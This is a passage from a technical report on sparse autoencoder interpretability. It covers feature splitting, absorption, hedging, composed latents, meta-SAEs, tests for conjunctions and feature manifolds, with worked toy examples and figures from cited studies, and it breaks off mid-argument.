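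Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised a more informative test, called stitching, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They add a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow SAE trained on the same activations and measure the reconstruction error. The error should fall if the latent carries information the narrow SAE lacks, and rise if the narrow SAE already has that information, because the combined dictionary then adds it twice.

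Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so Leask and colleagues sort the latents by decoder direction. They call a wide latent "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. For GPT-2 Small the threshold is 0.7. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart in the narrow SAE has a similarity of 0.35 and responds to words like "suggest" and "note".

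An earlier forum post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the full breakdown for two SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They added each of the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE separately.

| Similarity to nearest narrow latent | Latents that lower the error | Latents that raise the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below ("novel") | 628 | 29 | 657 |
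| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 | 879 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow SAE at once reduced its error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap between the two SAEs. This is good evidence that extra width doesn't only produce splits. Retraining noise is also too small to explain the novel latents, since 94% of latents have a counterpart above the threshold when the two SAEs are the same size, compared with 57% here.

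The reconstruction latents fit the splitting account better. Leask and colleagues swapped groups of them in for similar narrow latents. The swaps almost always reduced L0, so the wide SAE describes much the same information with fewer active latents. Their effect on error is less clear. The paper's main text reports that they reduce it on average, while an appendix and the earlier post report that most individual swaps increase it. Some wide latents also resemble several narrow ones, which suggests that they combine features instead of dividing them.

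The similarity threshold wrongly predicts whether a latent raises or lowers the error for 310 of the 1,536 latents, or one in five. Nearly a third of the latents it classifies as reconstruction latents lower the error, so the share of latents with new information could be 43% judging by similarity or 59% judging by the error. The second figure may be too high, because a duplicate can sometimes lower the error by restoring some of an activation that the L1 penalty has shrunk. Bussmann and Leask describe their threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, and it doesn't transfer between models, since Leask and colleagues had to use 0.4 for two Gemma 2 SAEs. Bussmann and Leask also did not test SAEs trained on MLP layers.

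Stitching also has a more basic problem that no choice of threshold would fix. It can separate new information about the activations from a second description of old information, but it can't show whether the network uses the new information. In the two-Gaussian example, a typical random latent has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the nearest ideal latent. All 1,000 would therefore count as novel, and adding one to the ideal dictionary should lower the error, because it reconstructs noise that the two ideal latents leave out. Testing whether the network uses that information would require adding the latents and measuring the effect on the model's output, as Braun and colleagues do in their training objective.

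The gains from width also shrink quickly. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers the error in GPT-2 Small from 2.72 to 2.22, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 lowers it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Per added latent, the second step reduces the error by less than 1/400 as much as the first. The later latents might represent real but very rare features, or ever finer pieces of common ones.

### Splitting in a transcoder

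All of these measurements come from SAEs on attention heads or the residual stream, whereas a claim about computation would usually rest on a transcoder. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output, so splitting a feature by variation that the MLP ignores has no benefit. But the MLP's output on each token is a sum over many neurons, and the other neurons' contributions vary from token to token around any one neuron's contribution, much like the noise around μ. Several specific latents can match this variation better than one general latent, and the usual objective doesn't measure whether later layers respond to the difference.

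When this happens, the count of functions goes up, because each piece looks like a separate function even if the MLP computes only one that the pieces jointly reproduce. If an MLP has 10,000 neurons and its transcoder has 160,000 live latents, splitting each function into 16 pieces on average would account for the entire surplus of latents over neurons. That average is much higher than the SAE experiments suggest. However, the splitting doesn't have to be even, and a few features with hundreds of latents each could account for a large part of the surplus.

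Correcting the count is harder than in an SAE because similar decoder directions no longer indicate a split. One latent might detect Michael Jordan and another a different basketball player, and both might add "basketball" to the output. These are two functions with the same effect, and merging them would make the count too low. Two latents that each respond to an arbitrary half of the Michael Jordan tokens would have equally similar decoder directions, but these should be merged. Telling the cases apart requires comparing what activates the latents as well as what they write, then checking whether a single latent can replace both.

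## Absorption and merging: latents with exceptions the model may not have

Splitting adds latents for a feature that the dictionary already covers. With absorption, a general latent fails to fire in some cases where it should, and more specific latents fire instead. Someone reading the latents could conclude that the network computes a rule with exceptions when it has only the rule.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

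Absorption arises when a child feature occurs only together with a parent feature. For example, the feature for the word "short" (the child) occurs only with the feature for "starts with S" (the parent), which also occurs with many other words. Chanin and colleagues show why sparsity training favours absorption in this case. Let the parent and child have perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂, and let each feature have the value 1 when present. The activation vector is then w₁ with probability p₁₀ (parent alone), w₁ + w₂ with probability p₁₁ (both), and 0 otherwise.

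The dictionaries have two latents, no biases, and a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The first latent has encoder weights w₁ − δw₂ and decoder direction w₁. The second has encoder weights w₂ and decoder direction w₂ + δw₁.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the error term does not affect which δ minimizes the loss. The expected L1 is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ), which falls as δ rises. At δ = 0 each latent matches one feature, and at δ = 1 the parent's latent does not activate whenever the child is present.

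Part of this reduction is spurious, because the second decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, and a longer direction allows a smaller activation. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the decoder directions at length one. With this constraint, the second latent's activation on joint inputs is √(1 + δ²), and the total L1 there is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This total still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1, so absorption reduces the penalty on these inputs by a little under a third instead of half. It also reduces the number of active latents from two to one, but only at δ = 1.

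Shi and colleagues point out that the construction compares dictionaries within a single family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. But absorption does occur in trained SAEs. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on four features, one of which occurred only with another. The latents for those two features showed absorption, while the SAE recovered the two independent features correctly. They also found absorption in a larger toy example where the SAE had a fixed L0 and no L1 penalty.

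Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent activated at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27, matching the formulas above with δ = 0.78. When the parent's strength was lowered to 0.75, its latent didn't activate. Absorption also doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still dropped from 1 to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

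### A function that the dictionary adds

At δ = 1, the first latent computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the values of the parent and child. It is active when the parent is present and the child is absent. The network in this example only needs to store f₁ and f₂, and the dictionary's encoder computes "parent and not child" from them. This is an inference from the construction, since Chanin and colleagues study how reliable latents are as classifiers, not computation in superposition.

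The added function is only mildly nonlinear. "Parent and not child" is nonlinear over all four combinations of two binary features, but in a strict hierarchy the child never appears without the parent. On the three remaining combinations, f₁ − f₂ gives the same values without a ReLU. The ReLU matters when the difference is negative, which happens when the child is stronger than the parent or appears without it. Both probably happen in real activations.

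Absorption also doesn't increase the count by itself, since the example has two features and two latents. But it undermines the inference from features to functions, because the first latent no longer matches the function of the input that the network represents. The mistake would be more serious in a transcoder, where a researcher could list "starts with S, except for 'short'" as one of the MLP's functions even if the exception came from the sparsity penalty.

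### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the small model Gemma-2-2B, using the same first-letter feature they used to measure splitting. They prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. They trained linear probes to read this letter from the residual stream at the new word's token, then compared the probes with Gemma Scope latents on the same activations.

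One SAE at layer 3 has a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the probe for S classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

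To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So for this word, the model relies on the same S direction that the probe found across many words, and the exception is in the latent rather than the model.

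This is strong evidence about one word in one SAE. For a broader estimate, Chanin and colleagues searched for tokens where the probe identifies the letter correctly but none of the main latents for that letter activate. They count such a token as absorbed if the largest effect of any latent on the answer exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Shi and colleagues report mean rates of up to about 0.35. Rates rise with width and sparsity, and absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including some trained on Llama and Qwen models. Shi and colleagues also describe a similar trend in SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, where increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption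 for every architecture except Matryoshka SAEs.

The absorption rate is uncertain. Chanin and colleagues set its thresholds by hand, including the one for identifying the main latents, although they say that a wide range of values would work about as well. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The rate could also easily be too low, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The measure stops working at around layer 18 of 26, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and removing latents at the word has little effect.

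All these rates come from first-letter spelling, which is an unusually favourable case for absorption. A word's first letter never changes, so every latent for a specific word has a strict parent. Many other concepts depend on context and would form looser hierarchies. The rate is also a share of tokens, not latents, so it can't be used to correct N. An absorption rate of 0.35 could come from a few latents for common words or from thousands of latents for rare ones.

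### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but making them narrower leads to a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features, because it can reduce its error by reconstructing several features badly instead of one feature well.

One of their examples again uses a parent and child, but with a single latent for both. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but always misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.10. For a latent with the same encoder and decoder direction, the calculated average error is lowest when the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the child. This mixed latent reduces the error on joint inputs from 1 to 0.45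 and raises the error on parent-only inputs from 0 to 0.08, so the average falls to 0.07.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent activates no more often than a pure one. If the child sometimes occurs alone, the mixed latent activates more often, and Chanin and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty can then prevent the merging. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative component of the missing feature, and the penalty again makes no difference. If the features are independent, the latent represents its feature correctly.

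To measure hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, training should remove those parts from the old latents. The measure is how far the old decoder directions shift within the space spanned by the new ones, minus their shift within a space spanned by random directions. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, measured hedging was by far the highest at widths of 4,096 and below. It dropped a lot as width increased but never reached zero.

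In a separate test, they added one latent to an SAE that had 8,192. The new latent responded to CSS files (which set the appearance of web pages) in HTML code. Among the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking those files. Hedging should affect related pairs like this one most.

The small values at large widths are less convincing, because random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Ordinary differences between two training runs probably lie mostly along directions where the activations vary a lot, and newly trained latents would lie there too. Some of the remaining shift at 65,536 latents could come from these ordinary differences. The steep rise at small widths is much harder to explain that way.

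### The effect of L0

A dictionary can also merge features when it has enough latents but is allowed to use too few at once. If two features are present and only one latent can be active, a latent pointing between the features reconstructs the input better than a latent for either one. A tight limit on active latents also encourages absorption. In the parent and child example, a dictionary limited to one active latent per input can reconstruct every input exactly only if it has one latent along w₁ and another along w₁ + w₂, which is full absorption.

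Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 perpendicular, correlated features, of which 11 were active on an average input. They gave every SAE 50 latents, the correct number, and varied only L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 18, it still learned many of them but mixed others, and at 5, every latent was affected.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0, so it was not simply stuck in a poor solution. In a smaller example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features with L0 slightly too low, and training moved the latents away from those features. People often compare dictionaries by their reconstruction error at a given L0, but when L0 is too low, this would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

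Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that contain pieces of the same features should have similar directions. In their toy model, this similarity is lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents also perform best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

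The evidence that very low L0 values cause damage is good, but 200 is a much less certain target. On one Gemma layer, the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. In the first-letter experiments, single latents on Gemma-2-2B classified best at an L0 of about 25 to 100, and the best value differed between letters. There may be no single correct value. In one Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed more cleanly separated than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

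### Why narrowing does not give the true count

Wide dictionaries split and absorb features while narrow ones merge them, and the experiments give little reason to expect a width in between where these errors vanish and the number of latents equals the number of features. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents absorb more than those with 16,000, yet hedging is still detectable in the larger SAEs. Both errors can occur in the same dictionary, because training can split a common feature before related rare features have any latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train their first latents to reconstruct the activation without the others, reduce absorption, but those first latents form a narrow dictionary and so hedge more.

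An SAE can have the right number of latents and still learn the wrong ones. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had 50 latents for 50 features, and every latent mixed features together. The four-latent SAE also had as many latents as features, and it still absorbed one feature into another.

L0 also cannot be chosen before the width, because the right L0 depends on how many features the dictionary can represent, which depends on its width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features and found the cleanest latents near an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11, because a narrow dictionary should leave out the features it has no room for. Even at 7.6, the latents contained pieces of the missing features.

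### Merging by the model itself

In these toy experiments, the experimenter gives each feature its own direction, so any latent that mixes two features is wrong by definition. A trained network, however, may mix features itself. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features in their toy models sometimes merge into a single feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained models to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. The models arranged words by how often they appear together, so that overlap between the directions of active words helped to reconstruct them instead of only adding noise.

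If language models do the same, a latent that mixes two correlated features could be an accurate description of the model. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that calling a merged latent an error requires evidence about what the model represents. The objection also weakens the case for choosing L0 by minimising the similarity between decoder directions. If a model represents related features in similar directions, an accurate dictionary needs similar decoder directions too, and this method could favour the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested features with overlapping directions, and the measure still worked roughly as intended, but those overlaps came from crowding 50 features into 40 dimensions, not from correlations between the features.

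The objection is weaker where a latent changes with the dictionary's width. Adding a CSS latent changed the "rel" latent while the language model stayed the same, so at least one of the two versions of "rel" reflects the dictionary. But the change doesn't show which version is better. The original latent may have wrongly merged two features, or the extra latent may have split one feature that the model treats as a unit. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need an intervention like the one for "short", changing the "rel" and CSS components separately and checking whether later layers respond to them differently.

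## Composed latents: when the dictionary computes the conjunction

A narrow dictionary merges features because they are correlated, but a wide dictionary can combine even independent features, because using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using one for "red" and another for "triangle". Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and note that it can happen even when the features are functionally independent in the model. "Red and triangle" is a nonlinear function of its parts, so a composed latent looks like something a layer has computed.

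### A hundred latents from twenty features

Suppose a layer stores 10 colours and 10 shapes along 20 perpendicular directions of length one, and every input has exactly one colour and one shape. The activation vector is then c + s, where c is the colour's direction and s is the shape's. A dictionary can have one latent per feature, or one latent per combination with the unit-length decoder direction (c + s)/√2. Before shrinkage, they compare as follows:

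| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent per combination | 100 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. At penalty weight λ, the total loss is 2λ − λ²/2 with 20 latents and √2λ − λ²/4 with 100. The loss with 100 latents is lower at every λ for which the single-feature latents activate.

The latent for red triangles can compute its activation from the activation vector x as

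√2 · ReLU(c_red · x + s_triangle · x − 1)

Each dot product is 1 or 0, so the latent activates at √2 on red triangles and at 0 on everything else. The latent is the single-neuron AND from the beginning of the report, but the neuron is in the dictionary's encoder. The network stores 20 features and computes none of the 100 apparent ANDs.

Composition can inflate the number of latents quickly because it multiplies the attributes' values. Two attributes with 14 values each give 28 features and 196 combinations, so if each combination gets its own latent, 86% of the latents are surplus. That happens to be the share that artifacts would have to explain in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. Real dictionaries are unlikely to be composed this thoroughly.

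Combinations compete with other uses of the same latents. A single "red triangle" latent can join the 20 single-feature latents if "red" stops activating on triangles and "triangle" stops activating on red things, which is absorption in both directions. At λ = 0.4, this lowers the loss by 0.19 on every red triangle. Using the latent for a separate feature of length one that has no latent lowers the loss by 0.64 whenever that feature occurs. The combination is therefore the better use only if the pair is more than about 3.3 times as common as the missing feature. Frequent combinations should get latents before rare features do, and rare combinations may never get any.

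Composition also works less well when the parts vary in strength. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, a latent pointing halfway between them leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2.

Whether an SAE learns pair latents also depends on how many features are active at once. A reply to a comment about this on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers two groups of nine features with three active in each. Eighteen single-feature latents would have an L0 of 6, while 81 pair latents would have an L0 of 9, because each active feature in one group pairs with all three in the other. The reply concludes that a well-tuned SAE would learn the 18 single-feature latents. This is right under an L0 penalty, but not always under an L1 penalty. If exactly three features are active in each group every time,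 the nine active pair latents can each activate at √2/3 and reconstruct the input exactly, with an L1 of 4.24 instead of 6. If the number of active features varies, no fixed encoder scale is right for every input, which strengthens the case for single-feature latents.

### Why composition resembles superposed computation so closely

The AND of two sparse features is the standard target in theories of computation in superposition, including the universal-AND construction. These theories predict many precise, sparse ANDs, more than there are neurons, and a fully composed dictionary shows the same pattern. Interpretability scores can't reveal that the dictionary computed the conjunction, because "red triangle" correctly describes what the latent responds to. The latents are also different functions of the input with different meanings, unlike the pieces of an arbitrarily split feature.

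A linear classifier trained on the raw activations doesn't show whether the model computes the conjunction either, because the classifier's threshold computes the AND, just as the encoder's ReLU does. The colour reading for red plus the shape reading for triangle is 2 on red triangles and at most 1 elsewhere, so a threshold of 1.5 separates red triangles from everything else.

Transcoders can have the same problem. If an MLP has 20 neurons that each pass on one colour or shape, a transcoder can reproduce its output with 100 composed latents at a lower L1 than with 20 single-feature ones. Someone comparing latents with neurons would then count five functions per neuron, although the MLP has not combined any features. The Apollo post recommends methods that use more of a model's structure than one layer's activations, but its replies to comments concede that ordinary transcoders have similar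 problems to SAEs.

Another commenter on the post saw little harm in latents that break features down differently from the model, because the model's own breakdown might be recoverable from its later computations. The reply was that the same defence would justify working with individual neurons. The commenter answered that concepts are much harder to read from neurons, and that the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" doesn't matter. Red squares and red circles together cover all the red things in the example, so their combined effects should match the effects of "red". This is reasonable if the goal is to learn which concepts a model represents, but it doesn't settle how many there are, because the count is 20 in one description and 100 in the other.

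### Composed latents in a toy network

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a network that compressed four known features into two dimensions and reconstructed them. Two features, x₁ and x₂, stood for colours, and the other two, y₁ and y₂, stood for shapes. Every input had one x and one y. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along the other.

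In Anders and colleagues' first experiment, the active x and y always had the same strength. They trained five SAEs with the same settings, and only one found even a single original feature. Most latents pointed towards pairs such as x₂ with y₁. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, across nearly all learning rates and penalty weights. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty found the original features, but other runs with the same settings found pairs at a lower loss. Adding a penalty for similar decoder directions made no difference.

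A commenter pointed out that in the first experiment all the activations lie on the diagonals of a square, so the diagonals are arguably the real features of the data. Anders agreed that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" there. This objection applies less to the second experiment, where the activations fill the square evenly. The axes describe that data as well as the diagonals do, and both reconstruct every point exactly. But the average L1 is slightly lower for latents along the diagonals (0.94) than for latents along the axes (1), so the SAEs learned the diagonals.

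Anders and colleagues then let 75% of the inputs contain only one feature. More of the SAEs found the original features, but no learning rate or penalty weight made them do so reliably. The objective now seems to favor the original features. If the network stores the features as before and the SAE has four latents, the average L1 is about 0.63 with latents along the axes (the original features) and 0.77 with latents along the diagonals (the pairs). SAEs that still learned pairs had therefore probably got stuck in a poor solution. Another commenter suspected that using so few dimensions might be the cause.

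These experiments show that training can produce composed latents. They can't show that composition inflates the count, because two sets of two features give four latents whether the dictionary represents the features separately (2 + 2) or in pairs (2 × 2). Testing for inflation would require a setup closer to the 10 by 10 example.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the toy data, by contrast, each colour occurs with every shape, so the data contain evidence of the parts, but the sparsity penalty works against using it.

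### Taking decoder directions apart

If a language-model dictionary contains composed latents, their decoder directions should have components in common. In the colour-and-shape example, "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and all 100 directions fit in a 19-dimensional space. Bussmann and colleagues use high similarity between decoder directions as a sign of composition, although splitting also raises the similarity.

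Leask and colleagues looked for the parts directly with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small's residual stream. It reconstructs each direction from about four meta-latents on average and explains 55.47% of the variance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions share a lot of structure.

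Many of the meta-latents make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby include sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

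The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match in a small SAE and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This supports their view that wide dictionaries partly recombine the latents of narrow ones.

However, 2,304 isn't an estimate of the number of underlying features. A meta-SAE has a sparsity constraint too, and with 49,152 meta-latents it could copy every decoder direction and activate one at a time. It finds parts because it has to reconstruct about 21 directions per meta-latent. Feature splitting would also make reconstruction easier, since one meta-latent can stand for a cluster of near-duplicates. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, read the variance explained by meta-SAEs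 as a sign of many "redundant and composite" features, but that figure alone can't distinguish redundant features from composite ones. The remaining 45% of the variance could be noise or whatever is specific to Einstein.

The more serious gap is that a decoder direction describes what a latent adds to the reconstruction but not when that vector appears, and a claim about computation concerns both. Suppose an MLP detects "Albert" followed by "Einstein" and then writes "scientist", "German" and "famous" into the residual stream. That direction would decompose perfectly into three parts, even though the model computed the conjunction of the two names. The meta-SAE results therefore show that many latents aren't atomic, but not whether the model or the dictionary formed the combination.

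### Testing whether the model holds the conjunction

A conjunction that the model computes should change the activations in a way that the parts don't predict. Let h(red, triangle) be the average activation over inputs with red triangles, and compute

Δ = h(red, triangle) − h(red, square) − h(blue, triangle) + h(blue, square)

If the layer only adds a colour vector to a shape vector, the terms cancel and Δ is zero. They cancel even when the directions overlap, and the researcher can calculate Δ by labelling the inputs, without knowing the directions. If the layer adds an extra vector v for red triangles, Δ equals v.

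The calculation has to use the raw activations. A composed latent activates at √2 on red triangles and at zero in the other three cases, so computing Δ from the latent would always suggest a conjunction. The inputs also need to match in other respects. If the red triangles come from texts about road signs, a "road sign" feature could produce a nonzero Δ without any AND of colour and shape.

Before attributing v to a layer, we should check that the same calculation gives roughly zero on that layer's input. Otherwise the layer may only be passing v on. For example, a model might have a vector for "Starbucks" as soon as it processes the word, without ever combining "star" with "coffee".

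*Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, a forum post, describes a small network that should meet both conditions. The network detects whether a first name and a last name together belong to a famous person. With eight famous people, each person has a three-bit code, and six neurons represent the bits and their complements. Each neuron computes ReLU(first + last − 1), where each input is 1 if that name's code matches the neuron. A famous pair activates exactly three neurons and a mismatched pair activates fewer, so subtracting 2.5 from the total gives a positive score only for famous pairs. "Babe Jordan" activates none and scores −2.5. For 64 people, 12 neurons are enough.

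For two famous people with opposite codes, Δ is zero on the network's inputs, because the inputs only list the two names. The two real names activate three neurons each and the two swapped names activate none, so Δ is 1 on all six neurons. The formula ReLU(a + b − 1) is the same as in the colour-and-shape dictionary, but here the network's own neurons compute it.

Passing both tests doesn't show that the model uses the conjunction. Hänni and colleagues proved that random ReLU layers also contain readable ANDs, and a trained layer can produce similar by-products. The Apollo post gives the example of an MLP that approximates x² with ten neurons. Its activations can vary in many directions, but only one combination of the neurons feeds the output.

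The remaining test is therefore to remove v from inputs with red triangles, keeping the colour and shape vectors, and see whether the output changes more than it does after removing a random vector of the same length. Any part of v that lies along the colour and shape directions should stay, since removing it would weaken those vectors.

Ablating the composed latent is not a substitute. In the worked example, the latent contributes c + s to the reconstruction, so ablating it removes both the colour and the shape. The model's output would change a great deal even if no later layer used the combination. Ordinary ablation is therefore most misleading for latents that the dictionary composed.

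One successful test would establish only one conjunction. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, there are 81 independent contrasts like Δ. A claim about superposed computation would require showing that the layer computes more of these, or other nonlinear functions, than it has neurons.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have applied all these tests to the same conjunctions in a language-model dictionary. Two studies from 2026 approximate parts of them.

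*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) adds products of latent activations to an SAE's decoder. The ordinary encoder still computes the activations z, but the reconstruction also includes a learned vector for each pair of latents, multiplied by zᵢzⱼ, and similar terms for triples. If "star" and "coffee" together produce something that the sum of their vectors misses, the product term can represent it without a separate "Starbucks" latent.

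This is close to estimating Δ for every pair of latents at once. If activations contained large non-additive components, the product terms should reduce the reconstruction error. Koromilas and colleagues compared 12 pairs of dictionaries on four language models. To the precision they report, the error with product terms was lower in three pairs, the same in two and higher in seven. The changes were small, and the product terms had to share a few dozen directions, so they may have failed to capture interactions specific to particular pairs of latents. But the comparison shows no sign of a large non-additive component.

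Other results are more favourable to PolySAE. Its best single latent for a concept classified text about 8 percentage points better on average. The strength of the learned interactions barely correlated with how often two latents occurred together (r = 0.06), which is evidence that the product terms don't just record common pairs. GPT-4o-mini rated 8,550 of 70,000 interactions as strong matches for a combined concept. These results suggest that the product terms make the latents cleaner and often have a plausible meaning, but they don't establish that the language model uses the products.

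Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, when they added the directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Steering improved the target word's rank in 71% of 324 combinations of prompt and concept. But they added only the sum of the two ordinary decoder directions, without the product term. The model may have combined "Canada" and "oil" in its later layers, so the result does not show that the steered layer already represented the conjunction.

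Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, study how later layers respond to combinations of latents. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents, remove different subsets of their contributions and measure the model's response. They then test how well the summed effects of individual latents predict that response. On subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum leaves about 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% after a random rotation of the same 16 contributions. Adding terms for pairs of latents improves the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task.

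A nonzero interaction in this experiment comes from nonlinearity after the SAE's layer, since the effects would add up exactly if the later layers were linear. The measure also can't detect composition within a latent. "Red triangle" counts as one contribution, and its effect could add to the others whether the model or the dictionary formed the conjunction. The procedure would become informative if Ma and colleagues removed the colour, the shape and any leftover part of the latent's direction separately.

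## Feature manifolds: one continuous variable covered by many latents

Some variables are continuous, such as temperature, hue or position in a line of text, unlike the present-or-absent features involved in splitting, absorption and composition. A network may represent a continuous variable as a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space where each point stands for a different value. A latent can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, so a dictionary needs several latents to follow a curve. If the dictionary gives each small region of the curve its own latent, a single variable can produce dozens of latents that look like separate features.

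### Covering a circle with arcs

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from the unit circle in two dimensions. Four latents, in opposite pairs along two axes, can reconstruct every point. But the total loss kept falling slightly as the SAEs got wider, and levelled off only once they had dozens of latents. In an SAE with 24 latents, each covered an arc of the circle.

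The sparsity penalty explains the gain. Suppose the decoder directions are evenly spaced and the two nearest ones reconstruct each point exactly. With n latents, the average sum of their activations is then tan(π/n)/(π/n):

| Latents | Average L1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 1.0003 |

The sum can't fall below 1, its value when a latent points exactly at the data point. These figures describe an ideal dictionary, because with more than four latents a ReLU encoder can only approximate the required activations. Most of the reduction comes early, and going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the sum about 40 times as much as going from 24 to 100.

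Rotating all 24 latents around the circle by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so the boundaries between arcs are a matter of chance. Someone reading the latents would see 24 distinct detectors, each with a consistent meaning, although the data contain only one variable.

### Tiling at the expense of rare features

A wide dictionary has to divide its latents between tiling common manifolds and covering rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this choice by adapting a 2024 theory by Ari Brill of how neural networks allocate their capacity. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the losses for different features simply add up. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents, training amounts to distributing N latents so as to minimise

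p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

where L(n) is the average loss on inputs that contain the feature.

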